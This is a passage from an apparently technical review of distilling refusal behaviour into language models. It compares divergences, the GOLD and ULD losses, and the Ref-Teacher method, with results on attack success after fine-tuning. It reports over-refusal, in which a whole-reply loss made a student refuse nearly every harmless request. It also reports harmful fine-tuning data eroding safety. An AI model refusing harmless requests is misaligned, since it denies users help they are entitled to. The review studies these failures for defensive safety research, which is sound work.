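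Because the ULD loss compares sorted probabilities, it can penalise a student for moving towards the teacher's refusal. For example, if the teacher gives 0.95 to a refusal opening and 0.05 to "Sure", and the student gives the reverse, both sorted lists are (0.95, 0.05) and the loss is zero, even though the models favour opposite responses. If the student moves halfway towards refusing, its list becomes (0.5, 0.5) and the loss rises to 0.9. Taken alone, the loss at this position would keep the student complying.

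Shang and colleagues therefore used General On-Policy Logit Distillation (GOLD), which Hugging Face's *Unlocking On-Policy Distillation for Any Model Family* (2025) introduced as an extension of ULD. GOLD works in three steps.

1. GOLD divides both token sequences into groups that cover the same stretch of text. In the example, "ammon" and "ium" form one group, opposite the teacher's "ammonium".
2. It combines the probabilities within each group by multiplication. If the student gives 0.4 to "ammon" and then 0.9 to "ium", the group has a probability of 0.36, which is comparable with the teacher's probability for "ammonium".
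3. It looks for tokens with identical spelling in the two vocabularies and compares their probabilities directly. For the remaining tokens it falls back on ULD's sorted lists.

For the direct comparison, Shang and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the two distributions, measures the KL divergence of each from that average, and averages the two results. In the example with "Sure", it comes to 0.49 nats, close to its maximum of 0.69, so the student now incurs a large penalty. The weight of this term is the fraction of the teacher's vocabulary that has a match in the student's, and the ULD term gets the rest.

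GOLD works best when the vocabularies overlap. Hugging Face tested it on an arithmetic game with instruction-tuned students and a Qwen teacher. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which shares 64% of the combined vocabulary with the teacher, improved from 0.016 to 0.42. A Gemma student, which shares only 6.3%, improved from 0.023 to 0.03. Missing matches can also damage particular skills. *X-Token* (2026) reports that an OLMo student trained with GOLD solved only 4.09% of GSM8K problems, compared with 32.83% for a student trained with a different loss. *CSD* (2026) attributes such failures to number tokens that have no match and so receive harmful supervision. Refusals rely mostly on common English words, which different vocabularies are more likely to share. Shang and colleagues' Llama students also showed no comparable collapse in mathematics.

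A software fault is another possible source of error. In June 2026, Hugging Face reported that its original GOLD code could put the whole sequence into one group, corrupting the loss, when the student's tokenizer adds a token at the start of the text, as Llama-3's does, but the teacher's does not. Shang and colleagues do not state which version they used. If the fault affected their runs, a corrected version might give better results for the Llama students.

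### Survival after mathematics training

Shang and colleagues measured average ASR across four collections of harmful requests: HarmBench, TDC, JailbreakBench and AdvBench. They used a classifier to identify harmful replies. They then fine-tuned each model for one epoch on GSM8K, which contains nothing about safety, and measured ASR again. General ability, measured before this fine-tuning, is the average accuracy on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and WinoGrande (the last two test everyday reasoning). All the models in the table were trained on the same instruction and safety data.

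| Model | ASR before GSM8K | ASR after GSM8K | Rise (points) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM with safety post-training | 0.16% | 0.80% | 0.64 | 27.42% |
| SmolLM2 with safety post-training only | 2.58% | 14.16% | 11.58 | 48.00% |
| SmolLM2, on-policy, post-trained teacher | 1.78% | 15.82% | 14.04 | 48.12% |
| SmolLM2, off-policy, SafeLM teacher | 0.31% | 15.47% | 15.16 | 46.51% |
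| SmolLM2, on-policy, SafeLM teacher | 0.16% | 5.16% | 5.00 | 48.20% |

On-policy distillation from SafeLM produced the only student that kept most of its safety. Its ASR after fine-tuning was about a third that of the model with safety post-training alone, and the lowest of any student on all four collections. The student also kept its general ability. Its GSM8K accuracy was 30.71%, almost six times the teacher's, even though the teacher had scored thousands of its tokens. The safety loss covers only the safety prompts, and the student learns to answer ordinary questions from the instruction data, so training does little to make it copy the teacher's mathematics.

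Before the mathematics training, however, every student was already very safe. The instruction data contain refusals, so safety post-training alone lowered the ASR to 2.58%, leaving little room for distillation to improve it. The experiment therefore provides only weak evidence about whether a teacher's probabilities can teach a base model to refuse. Its clearest finding is about how much of the safety remains after further training.

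In the sample replies, the initial model listed tools when asked for the best ones for scraping email addresses. After 250 training steps, the student began with "I'm sorry" but then offered information about popular tools. By step 500, it refused without naming any. The student had learned the opening of a refusal before it learned to withhold the information, but one prompt cannot show how common this sequence was.

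### Which part of the method made the difference

Shang and colleagues conclude that durable safety requires both a safety-pretrained teacher and on-policy training. The evidence is stronger for the first requirement. Replacing SafeLM with a teacher that had learned safety after pretraining, while still training on the student's own text, gave an ASR of 15.82%, slightly higher than with no distillation. So on-policy training with just any safe teacher is not enough. The post-trained teacher may have added little because the student was already learning from the same kind of safety data.

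The case for on-policy text is less clear, because the off-policy run also switched from reverse to forward KL, and either change could explain its ASR of 15.47%. A run with teacher-written text and reverse KL, or one with student-written text and forward KL, would help separate the two effects and show how much KL direction matters for refusals.

To support their explanation, Shang and colleagues looked at harmful words that the base SmolLM2 produced when continuing harmful prompts. At those positions, on-policy distillation reduced the words' probabilities far more than off-policy distillation did, and almost as much as in SafeLM with safety post-training. Safety post-training of SmolLM2 had little effect. This fits the idea that the teacher corrects the student in places the teacher's own text would seldom reach. But the researchers chose the five words shown because both the on-policy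 student and SafeLM suppressed them strongly, so the size of the gap may not be typical. The two changes in the off-policy run also affect this comparison.

The researchers also did not compare distillation with training SmolLM2 directly on the full documents the prompts came from, which were part of SafeLM's own pretraining data, using the usual next-token loss. If direct training had produced equally durable safety, the student would not have needed the teacher's probabilities.

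The exact figures also call for some caution, because Shang and colleagues give a single figure for each condition, without a margin of error, and the average gives a small collection the same weight as a large one. The TDC scores are all multiples of two, which suggests a collection of about 50 prompts. If so, the on-policy student gave about four harmful answers (8%) and the post-trained model about ten (20%). The gap is consistent across the collections, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it, but its size is uncertain.

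How much safety survives also depends on the later training. In these tests, SafeLM with safety post-training had an ASR of 0.80% after fine-tuning on GSM8K, while Maini and colleagues measured 20.0% for a model with the same three kinds of safety data. Differences in the fine-tuning settings probably account for much of this gap. A student that stays safe after one epoch of gentle fine-tuning may become less safe after a longer or more aggressive run.

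Shang and colleagues do not report results on over-refusal. Maini and colleagues tested their own models on 300 harmless requests that sound sensitive and found that safety pretraining did not increase refusals. But as the diaper advertisement showed, SafeLM does sometimes decline harmless requests, and a student trained on its probabilities might learn to do the same. The general benchmarks would probably not reveal this, because questions about science or arithmetic rarely sound dangerous.

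### Larger students from another family

The Llama students are larger than their teacher, and Llama-3-8B is almost five times its size. Distillation usually uses a teacher larger than the student, but here the teacher only needs to supply judgements about safety.

| Student and training | ASR before GSM8K | ASR after GSM8K | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, safety post-training only | 0.55% | 18.74% | 51.29% |
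| Llama-3.2-3B, distilled with ULD | 1.05% | 23.58% | 49.12% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, distilled with GOLD | 1.70% | 11.57% | 51.10% |
| Llama-3-8B, safety post-training only | 0.47% | 16.66% | 52.08% |
| Llama-3-8B, distilled with GOLD | 0.44% | 11.86% | 54.51% |

GOLD reduced the damage from the mathematics training in both models, but by less than distillation did in SmolLM2. ULD left the 3B student less safe than safety post-training alone did, as one would expect from a loss that can't distinguish a refusal from compliance when their probabilities have the same shape. Before the mathematics training, the GOLD-trained 3B student was slightly less safe than the model without distillation, which again suggests that most of the initial safety gain came from the instruction data.

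The average for Llama-3-8B combines an improvement on one benchmark with a worse result on another. Distillation reduced ASR after fine-tuning from 28% to 10% on TDC, but on JailbreakBench the distilled model ended at 18%, compared with 15% for safety post-training alone. It is hard to say why the Llama results are weaker, because these students differ from SmolLM2 in size, model family and tokenizer, and their main loss is a Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of reverse KL. The Llama experiments did not include off-policy runs or runs with a post-trained teacher, so the evidence that both ingredients are necessary comes only from SmolLM2.

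Shang and colleagues also tried SafeLM as a teacher for Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model that accepts images as well as text. It had already received safety training on VLGuard, an image dataset. After fine-tuning on science questions, ASR rose from 0% to 33.26% with the VLGuard training alone and to 8.82% with distillation from SafeLM, although SafeLM was never given an image. This extends the result to a very different student, but SafeLM is the only safety-pretrained model that Shang and colleagues tested as a teacher of refusals, and few others are available. A teacher with different pretraining data might transfer its safety more easily, or not at all.

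### Training that includes harmful examples

Fine-tuning on mathematics weakens safety by accident. For a harder test, Shang and colleagues replaced part of the GSM8K data with harmful questions and answers from the BeaverTails dataset, keeping the total number of examples fixed. They measured ASR on 500 other harmful BeaverTails questions, using a different classifier from the one in the main tests.

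After training on mathematics data with no harmful examples, the ASR was 21.40% for the distilled SmolLM2 and 38.40% for the model with safety post-training alone. With 10% harmful examples, the figures were 51.00% and 57.40%, and with 20% the two models no longer differed. SafeLM remained much safer, with an ASR of 23.20% when 20% of the data were harmful and 40.80% when 40% were, so the student had acquired only part of the teacher's resistance. Even without harmful examples, the distilled model's ASR was about four times the 5.16% in the main results, which shows how much apparent safety depends on the questions and the judge.

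Research on unlearning, which tries to remove a capability from a trained model, offers a possible reason for the gap. Shang and colleagues cite *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, in which Lee, Foote and colleagues tested whether models could relearn capabilities they had been trained to forget. Ordinary unlearning tended to hide a capability but leave it in the weights, so a little training could restore it. Distilling the unlearned model into a randomly initialised student made the forgetting much harder to reverse, because the teacher's outputs no longer showed the capability and the student had never had it. This depended on the starting weights. When Lee and colleagues took a model that already had the capability and trained it to match the outputs of one that had never learned it, the two behaved almost identically at first, but the first model relearned the capability much faster.

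The SmolLM2 and Llama students resemble that second case because both started from ordinary pretrained weights. Distillation changes how they respond to harmful requests but probably leaves most of their harmful knowledge in place, so examples of harmful answers can bring the old behaviour back. SafeLM has no ordinary pretraining to revert to. Starting the students from random weights might give more durable results, but it would require far more training and lose the general ability that made SmolLM2 and Llama worth using.

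Shang and colleagues ran an unlearning experiment with a student that already had the hazardous knowledge. The teacher came from the Deep Ignorance project, which removed hazardous biology from its pretraining data, and the student was Zephyr-7B-beta, a chat model that had already been through post-training. They compared distillation with RMU, a standard unlearning method that disrupts the model's internal activity on hazardous text. Both models were then trained on GSM8K, which contains no biology. On a test of hazardous biology, where lower scores mean better forgetting, the RMU model's accuracy rose from 28.07% to 36.25%, while the distilled model's rose only from 31.32% to 31.97%. Distillation reduced general ability more, with an average accuracy of 51.43% compared with 56.94% for RMU. The result shows that the distilled model's forgetting survives unrelated training, but it does not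 test whether deliberate retraining on hazardous biology, the kind of attack that Lee and colleagues used, could restore the knowledge.

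## Comparing forward KL, reverse KL and other divergences on refusals

Shang and colleagues' results leave it unclear which direction of the KL is better for teaching refusals. The gradient of each divergence with respect to the student's logits gives part of the answer, because it determines how hard a training step pushes each token's probability up or down. When the student hardly ever refuses, forward KL's push towards refusal is more than ten times as strong as reverse KL's, but reverse KL pushes harder when the student already refuses fairly often.

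### The gradient at a single position

Take a fixed context, and write T(v) and S(v) for the probabilities that the teacher and student give to token v as the next token. Raising one of the student's logits, z_v, changes the log-probability of every token, because the softmax makes the probabilities add up to one:

∂ log S(u) / ∂z_v = 1[u = v] − S(v).

Here 1[u = v] equals 1 if u and v are the same token and 0 otherwise. In forward KL, only the term −Σ T(u) log S(u) depends on the student. Its derivative is −Σ T(u) · (1[u = v] − S(v)), and since the teacher's probabilities also add up to one, this simplifies to

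∂ KL(T || S) / ∂z_v = S(v) − T(v).

Reverse KL is Σ S(u) log( S(u) / T(u) ), where the student's probabilities appear both as weights and inside the logarithm. The changes inside the logarithm cancel out. The changes in the weights, S(u) · (1[u = v] − S(v)), leave

∂ KL(S || T) / ∂z_v = S(v) · [ log( S(v) / T(v) ) − KL(S || T) ].

Strauss and colleagues give the same two expressions for on-policy training, each multiplied by the probability that the student generates the context. That probability is one for the first token of a reply.

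The important difference is the factor S(v) at the front of the reverse KL gradient. In the earlier example, the teacher opens with a refusal with probability 0.95 and the student with probability 0.01. Treating refusal openings as one token and everything else as another, the gradients on the refusal logit are

forward KL: 0.01 − 0.95 = −0.94,

reverse KL: 0.01 · (−4.55 − 2.91) ≈ −0.075.

Training moves against the gradient, so both values make a refusal more likely. The gradient of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which GOLD uses for its direct comparison, is half the reverse KL gradient with the teacher replaced by the average of the teacher and student. The table shows how the three gradients change as the student refuses more often.

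| Student's refusal probability | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | −0.95 | −0.00002 | −0.000007 |
| 0.001 | −0.95 | −0.010 | −0.003 |
| 0.01 | −0.94 | −0.075 | −0.022 |
| 0.1 | −0.85 | −0.46 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | −0.45 | −0.74 | −0.12 |
| 0.9 | −0.05 | −0.07 | −0.01 |

The top rows describe a base model that almost never refuses, and there reverse KL barely pushes the model. Once the refusal probability passes about 0.22, reverse KL pushes harder than forward KL. Reverse KL can therefore work well if something else first makes refusals more common, such as an instruction in the prompt or, as with SmolLM2, ordinary training on written refusals.

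The two directions also favour different wordings. Suppose the teacher gives 0.60 to "I cannot" and 0.35 to "I apologize", while the student gives them 0.001 and 0.05. Forward KL pushes up "I cannot" about twice as hard as "I apologize", because the student's shortfall is larger there. Reverse KL pushes up "I apologize" about 25 times as hard as "I cannot", because the student already uses it more. Either opening works for a refusal, so reverse KL's bias toward "I apologize" does no harm here.

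### How much slower reverse KL can be

The gradient of reverse KL grows as refusals become more likely, so training can still be fast when the gradient starts small. In the two-token example, suppose each update changes the logits directly, with a step size of 1. A student that starts with a refusal probability of 0.01 passes one half after 3 updates with forward KL and 10 with reverse KL. If it starts at one in a million, it takes 8 updates with forward KL and about 32,000 with reverse KL.

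Strauss and colleagues prove a general version of this. For a token that the teacher favours and to which the student initially gives a very small probability p, the number of updates needed to get close to the teacher's probability grows at most in proportion to ln(1/p) with forward KL. With reverse KL or Jensen–Shannon, it grows at least in proportion to

(1/p)^a / ln(1/p), where a = 1 / (1 + ln(|V| − 1))

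and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. An equal mixture of forward and reverse KL is about as fast as forward KL alone. In the example at 0.01, the mixture has a gradient of −0.51, so it keeps about half of forward KL's push.

The proof assumes a simplified student whose logits can change independently in every context. Its guarantee also weakens as the vocabulary grows. With two tokens, a is 1, but with 150,000 it is only about 0.08, so the proven gap is far smaller for a real language model. Experiments are needed to show whether the gap matters in practice.

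In their clearest test, Strauss and colleagues trained a student, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, to complete short Python programs with the names of functions that came out after the student's release. The teacher, a larger base model fine-tuned on the answers, named the right function in 94% of cases. On prompts where the student initially gave the first token of the name a probability of at most 0.001, forward KL and the equal mixture soon brought it to the teacher's level, while reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon were much slower. They computed each divergence over the whole vocabulary, so the slow learning did not come from failing to sample the right token. The gap also remained even though they used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales small gradients. A refusal opening that a base model almost never produces presents a similar problem, although the model knows the words well from other contexts.

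### Whole replies and over-refusal

These results apply to losses that compare the models token by token. A loss can also compare the probabilities of whole replies, which is how Strauss and colleagues produced the student that refused nearly every harmless request. Their theory explains the failure precisely. At each position, the gradient of reverse KL over whole replies equals the gradient of token-level reverse KL with an altered teacher, whose probability for token v is proportional to

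T(v) · exp( −KL between student and teacher over the rest of the reply, after v ).

For example, the teacher might refuse a harmless request 17.5% of the time. Suppose the two models differ over the rest of the reply by 1 nat after a refusal opening and by 5 nats after a helpful one. The altered weights are then 0.175 · e^(−1) = 0.064 for refusing and 0.825 · e^(−5) = 0.006 for helping, so the altered teacher refuses 92% of the time. With long, helpful answers, the real distortion could be much greater.

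With the whole-reply loss, the student also tends to learn positions in reverse order. Its probabilities for earlier tokens cannot settle until its probabilities for later tokens match the teacher's, whereas with a token-level loss the early tokens usually settle first. Strauss and colleagues show how much this can slow training, using a maze-like task of L left-or-right choices in which the teacher strongly prefers the correct first turn. After the wrong first turn, the teacher chooses at random, as the untrained student does, so their probabilities already match there. After one update with the whole-reply loss, the student favours the wrong first turn, and the number of updates it needs to recover grows exponentially with L². With token-level losses, the number of updates needed grows roughly in proportion to L · ln L.

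The requests in the over-refusal experiment came from WildJailbreak, a dataset of plainly worded requests and requests disguised as jailbreaks. The prompt instructed both Qwen3 models to refuse anything they considered unsafe. Token-level forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence all moved the instruction-tuned student's refusal rates towards the teacher's, so only the whole-reply loss caused over-refusal.

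Gemma-3-4B-it, an instruction-tuned student taught by the larger Gemma-3-27B-it, showed the same pattern. With the instruction wording used for Qwen, the Gemma student initially refused 10% of harmless requests and the teacher 32%, so copying the teacher would itself have made the student over-refuse. Strauss and colleagues changed the wording to avoid this. With the new wording, the student initially refused 19.5% and the teacher 12%.

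Letting the Qwen models reason before answering lowered the teacher's refusal rate on harmless requests to 7.5% but only delayed the failure of the whole-reply loss. When asked how to exterminate computer viruses, one student replied "I refuse to answer" after reasoning that the question was safe.

These experiments provide good evidence for comparing the models token by token. They provide little evidence about which token-level divergence to use, because all three worked and neither student started with refusals so rare that the gradient of reverse KL would vanish.

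### Varying only the divergence

The most direct comparison comes from *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A model that refuses a request in English may comply with the same request in Javanese or Swahili, and the paper uses the model's behaviour in English to correct this. In its method, Multilingual Self-Distillation (MSD), the student is given a harmful request in the target language. The teacher is a frozen copy of the same model that also receives the English version, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in the target language. Because of this extra text, called the privileged context, nobody has to write refusals in any language.

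Qin and colleagues minimise the reverse KL at each token and weight each position by two factors. The first is high when the teacher is confident, meaning that the entropy over its 32 most probable tokens is low. The second is one minus the student's probability for the teacher's most probable token. These weights concentrate the loss on positions where the teacher is confident and the student gives the teacher's top token a low probability. They rescale the weights to average one over the reply.

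Training used requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. The tests covered those languages and six others, with 315 harmful requests per language from MultiJail and 500 from PKU-SafeRLHF. Both students in the divergence comparison, Qwen3-8B and LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, were already tuned for instruction following and safety. The table gives the average ASR over the ten languages.

| Divergence | Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | Qwen3-8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | LLaMA-3-8B, MultiJail | LLaMA-3-8B, PKU-SafeRLHF |
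|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.68% | 22.08% | 21.21% | 15.82% |
| Forward KL | 12.79% | 9.53% | 2.67% | 3.84% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 10.85% | 8.02% | 2.38% | 2.62% |
| Reverse KL | 10.04% | 7.62% | 2.03% | 1.78% |

Reverse KL gave the lowest attack success rate in all four comparisons, and forward KL gave the highest. However, every divergence achieved most of the improvement over the starting model, and some of the gaps between them are small. For the LLaMA student on MultiJail, forward and reverse KL differ by about 20 of 3,150 replies. Qin and colleagues report only one figure per condition, so the effect of chance in training is unknown.

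The Qwen figures are harder to interpret because Qin and colleagues count invalid replies, such as garbled or irrelevant text, as successful attacks. After training with reverse KL, 60.95% of the Qwen student's Swahili replies on MultiJail were invalid and only 6.67% were unsafe. The invalid Swahili replies alone account for about 6.1 points of its average ASR of 10.04%. A difference between the divergences could therefore come from how well each student writes Swahili. The LLaMA results are better evidence because that model gave a negligible number of invalid replies. Its largest gap, 3.84% against 1.78% on PKU-SafeRLHF, also fits the usual argument for reverse KL. The teacher had an ASR of 3.60% there, and reverse KL penalises a student less for leaving out the teacher's unsafe replies.

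The weights may also have helped reverse KL in particular. When the student gives the teacher's most likely refusal opening a probability of 0.01, the second factor is 0.99, and it falls to 0.1 once that probability reaches 0.9. The weights therefore strengthen the loss where the gradient of reverse KL is weak. The reverse KL scores in the comparison match those of the full method, which suggests that the comparison used the weights. Without them, the LLaMA student trained with reverse KL had an ASR of 3.33% on MultiJail, worse than the 2.67% for forward KL in the comparison. Testing both directions without the weights would show how much of the advantage comes from reverse KL itself.

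MSD's on-policy and off-policy versions both use reverse KL, so comparing them helps separate the effect of the text's source from that of the KL direction. On MultiJail, switching from teacher-written to student-written text reduced ASR from 8.86% to 2.48% for LLaMA-2-7B-chat and from 10.41% to 5.94% for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. For Qwen3-8B the two were almost equal, at 10.04% and 9.90%. The LLaMA-3 student did better with its own text on MultiJail but slightly worse on PKU-SafeRLHF. On-policy text can therefore help without a change in KL direction, but how much it helps depends heavily on the student.

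The LLaMA-3 student kept its general ability even though the loss has no KL anchor. It scored 48.16% on MMMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU, compared with 48.17% before training. When Qin and colleagues changed the teacher's privileged context from the English request and the instruction to a ready-made refusal, the student's MMMLU score fell to 18.58% and its ASR on MultiJail was 11.55%. They report only ASR for the divergence comparison, so it does not show whether reverse KL also led to more refusals of harmless requests.

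### Distilling a guard model into a soft prompt

In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) test objectives beyond the KL family with a different kind of teacher, a language model paired with a guard model. The guard model reads each finished reply and replaces it with a fixed refusal if it seems unsafe. Many products use such a pair, but running two models takes a lot of memory and compute for a phone. They train a soft prompt, a short sequence of learned vectors placed before the user's text, and leave the model's own weights unchanged. Their students were four small instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, compressed to 4 bits per weight.

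The paired system returns the student's original reply, y, with probability g and the fixed refusal with probability 1 − g, where g is the guard's probability that y is safe. Alfarra and colleagues compare four ways to train the soft prompt.

- Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It limits how far the student's behaviour can depart from the teacher's. If the distance is 0.05, their theorem ensures that the share of unsafe replies differs by at most 10 percentage points.
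- Their KL objective is forward KL from the paired system to the student. Its guarantee is looser. A KL of 0.05 nats over whole replies allows a difference of up to 32 points, and at 0.5 nats the bound rules out nothing.
- Perplexity training is the ordinary next-token loss on a given dataset, so the guard plays no part in it.
- The policy-gradient objective, REINFORCE, has the student write replies and rewards those that the guard considers safe. It has no term for usefulness, so a student that refuses everything could earn full marks.

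Total variation is hard to minimise directly, so Alfarra and colleagues train on a version with logarithms. It raises the probability of y with weight g and that of the refusal with weight 1 − g, but stops raising either one once the student's probability for it reaches its weight. Until then, its gradient is the same as that of forward KL. The total probability of a long reply is tiny, so y will rarely reach this limit. In practice the two objectives differ mainly in how far they raise the probability of the fixed refusal, which probably explains why Alfarra and colleagues found both effective despite their different guarantees.

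The part of the loss that preserves safe replies is similar to the KL anchor, since it trains the student to keep giving its original answers to ordinary requests. Neither REINFORCE nor perplexity training compares the student with the paired system in this way. Alfarra and colleagues report that soft prompts trained by distillation gave a consistently better balance of safety and usefulness than either method, and also beat other small additions to the model, including low-rank adapters. The soft prompts add less than 1% to memory use and less than 10% to computation. These results support distillation over the alternatives, but they are not evidence against reverse KL, which was not among the objectives. They do show that a forward-type objective can transfer refusals well when the target is one fixed sentence, because the student then has no variety of refusals to cover.

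### Choosing a direction for a given student

The case for reverse KL on refusals rests mainly on the multilingual comparison, where both starting models already answered roughly four in five harmful requests safely. Results in mathematics offer some support for using it on base models too. Strauss and colleagues used teachers of several sizes to train Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which initially solved 13.0% of test problems. With a 4-billion-parameter teacher, the student solved 51.6% after training with reverse KL and 49.9% with forward KL. With a 32-billion-parameter teacher, it solved 51.5% and 47.5% respectively. Forward KL seems to push a small student to imitate reasoning it can't carry out reliably, whereas reverse KL builds on methods it already uses. This advantage may be smaller for safety, because refusing a request takes much less skill than solving a maths problem.

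None of these experiments compares forward and reverse KL on refusals in a base model that rarely refuses, which is the case where their gradients differ most. The programming results suggest that reverse KL alone would be a poor choice for such a model. A sensible step before choosing a loss is to measure how much probability the starting model gives to refusal openings. If that probability is well below 1%, forward KL or an equal mixture is safer, at least until refusals become common. For a student that already refuses a fair share of harmful requests, reverse KL is a reasonable default, though its measured advantage is modest.

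## Teaching refusals while training on ordinary tasks: Ref-Teacher and ROPD

The students in the comparisons of KL direction had no new task to learn, but developers often want a model to learn a new task while continuing to refuse harmful requests. For example, a company that sells fine-tuning as a service trains a model on whatever data each customer uploads, and a few harmful questions with harmful answers can undo the model's safety training. Ref-Teacher and ROPD both address this by using different training signals for harmful prompts and task data. Ref-Teacher trains a base model on a new task while distilling refusals into it from a safety teacher. ROPD repairs a model that has already learned its task from contaminated data.

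### Preparing the Ref-Teacher

The usual procedure is to train a base model to refuse and then fine-tune it on the customer's data. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* proposes fine-tuning the base model directly and keeping the safety training in a separate teacher. The main student was the base model Llama3-8B. Before training, it gave harmful answers to 74.6% of the test prompts and solved 14.2% of GSM8K problems.

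The teacher is a second copy of the same base model. The researchers trained it on 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals, from the BeaverTails dataset, and 5,000 harmless prompts with helpful answers, from Alpaca. They used the ordinary next-token loss and added a term that makes the teacher's internal activity easier to read. At each layer, a language model represents each token as a vector. The researchers took the vector for each prompt's last token at one chosen layer, averaged these vectors separately for harmful and harmless prompts, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference is the refusal feature, R, an idea they took from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*.

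Cosine similarity measures how closely a prompt's vector f(x) points in the direction of R. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. The extra term pushes harmful prompts towards 1 and harmless prompts towards −1:

L_sep = mean of |1 − cos(f(harmful), R)| + |1 + cos(f(harmless), R)|.

A harmful prompt at 0.8 and a harmless one at 0.1 together contribute 0.2 + 1.1 = 1.3. The teacher's full loss is the next-token loss plus 0.1 · L_sep. Because the vectors change during training, the researchers recalculated R at regular intervals. The shortest interval they tried, with 30 new prompts of each kind, worked best.

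This training made the feature much better at separating some kinds of text. With the best threshold for each dataset, the untrained base model distinguished BeaverTails prompts from GSM8K problems with 97.7% accuracy, but from the film-review sentences in SST2 with 61.3%. The prepared teacher reached 99.5% for GSM8K and 100% for SST2.

### The student's loss

The researchers then froze the teacher and used it in two ways. It filters the customer's data by discarding any prompt whose cosine similarity to R is above 0.9. It also supplies soft refusal labels, which are its next-token probabilities on safety examples. The student minimises

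L = (1/N_user) Σ w_i · CE(x_i, y_i) + α t² · (1/N_safe) Σ KL( T_t || S_t ).

CE is the cross-entropy loss on the customer's answer y_i to prompt x_i, and w_i is 0 if the example is discarded and 1 otherwise. The second sum runs over safety examples reused from the teacher's training, since the teacher's labels should be most reliable on those. T_t and S_t are the teacher's and student's distributions after their logits are divided by a temperature t. A temperature above 1 flattens the distributions, and the factor t² offsets the smaller gradients that a high temperature produces.

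The best settings were α = 0.1 and t = 1, which give a forward KL on unmodified probabilities a tenth of the weight of the task loss. Raising the temperature to 5 while keeping α at 0.1 flattened the labels further and increased the attack success rate (ASR) from 0.5% to 12.8%. At t = 1, raising α to 5 cut GSM8K accuracy from 49.0% to 40.5% without making the student any safer.

Training is off-policy because the teacher scores refusals that are already in the dataset. Unlike the general two-term loss, this loss has no KL anchor, so only the customer's correct answers maintain ordinary behaviour.

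### Soft labels and conflicting gradients

The argument for soft labels starts from a problem with training on two objectives. Let g_task and g_safe be the gradients of the two losses. A small step of size η that lowers the task loss changes the safety loss by about

−η · (g_safe · g_task).

If the two gradients have a negative cosine similarity, this change is positive, so learning the task makes the model less safe. The researchers call this a gradient conflict. When they trained the base model on 1,000 customer examples and 1,000 written refusals with hard labels, 35% of the gradients they compared conflicted. The figure rose to 46% when half of the customer data was harmful. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also found that the cosine similarity stayed around zero during fine-tuning and was often negative.

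The researchers claim that soft labels reduce these conflicts because they carry more information and produce a smoother loss surface. An example at one token position shows how this might work. Suppose the teacher gives 0.60 to "I cannot" and 0.35 to "I apologize", and the student already matches it. If the written refusal begins with "I apologize", the hard label has a gradient of 0.35 − 1 = −0.65 on that token and +0.60 on "I cannot". Training then changes the weights just to favour one acceptable wording over another, which can interfere with the task. The soft label has a gradient of zero, so it doesn't cause these changes. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) similarly argues for matching an aligned model's full distribution, because it shows which tokens are safe and by what margin.

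This removes noise, but not a real conflict between the objectives. Hard labels sampled from the teacher match soft ones on average, so if their average gradient opposes the task gradient, the soft-label gradient will too. The frequency of conflicts is also a poor predictor of how much safety a model loses. In the usual two-stage procedure, only about 4% of gradients conflicted, yet the model ended with an ASR of 71.3% when half of the customer data was harmful. A model can evidently lose its ability to refuse with few conflicts if nothing in the new training data reinforces refusal.

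### Safety and accuracy as harmful data increase

The researchers used 1,000 customer examples, some of them harmful examples from BeaverTails and the rest from GSM8K. They measured ASR, which they call the harmful score, on 1,000 other BeaverTails prompts. The table compares the two-stage procedure, joint training of the base model with hard refusal labels and no filter, and the full Ref-Teacher method. Each cell gives ASR, then GSM8K accuracy.

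| Harmful share of customer data | Two-stage | Base model, hard labels | Ref-Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2% / 41.1% | 0.9% / 47.6% | 0.9% / 48.8% |
| 10% | 16.2% / 39.9% | 2.0% / 47.9% | 1.0% / 49.0% |
| 50% | 71.3% / 37.1% | 15.7% / 45.0% | 0.9% / 44.8% |

Ref-Teacher's ASR was only 1.3% even when all of the customer data was harmful. Other defences lost much more accuracy in exchange for safety. LDIFS, which is designed to preserve a model's internal features, kept ASR to 14.7% when half the data was harmful, but its GSM8K accuracy was just 15.4%. Ref-Teacher also worked on two other base models. With 10% harmful data, its ASR was 1.3% for Gemma2-9B and 0.6% for Qwen2-7B.

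Joint training with hard labels, which doesn't use the teacher, already achieves much of the improvement in safety and accuracy over the two-stage procedure. The researchers attribute this to the base model being a better starting point, but the two-stage model also sees no safety examples while it learns the task, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. The teacher improves safety only when the data contains harmful examples, since joint training with hard labels is as safe as Ref-Teacher on clean data.

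An ablation in an earlier version of the paper separates the filter from the soft labels, with 10% harmful data.

| Filter | Refusal labels | ASR | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Hard | 14.0% | 48.7% |
| Off | Soft | 8.9% | 46.6% |
| On | Hard | 0.7% | 47.3% |
| On | Soft | 0.5% | 49.0% |

The filter accounts for nearly all of the safety gain. With it on, soft labels add 1.7 points of accuracy and prevent two more harmful answers in a thousand, which is less than the variation between training runs in the main results. With it off, they reduce ASR by about 5 points but lower accuracy by 2.1. If soft labels worked mainly by resolving conflicts, safety and accuracy should both have improved.

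The first row of the ablation is also hard to reconcile with the earlier table, where hard labels without a filter gave an ASR of only 2.0% at the same harmful share. A lower weight on the refusal loss in the ablation could explain the difference. If so, the choice of weight may matter more than the choice between hard and soft labels, and the ablation may overstate the benefit of soft labels.

### ROPD's two frozen teachers

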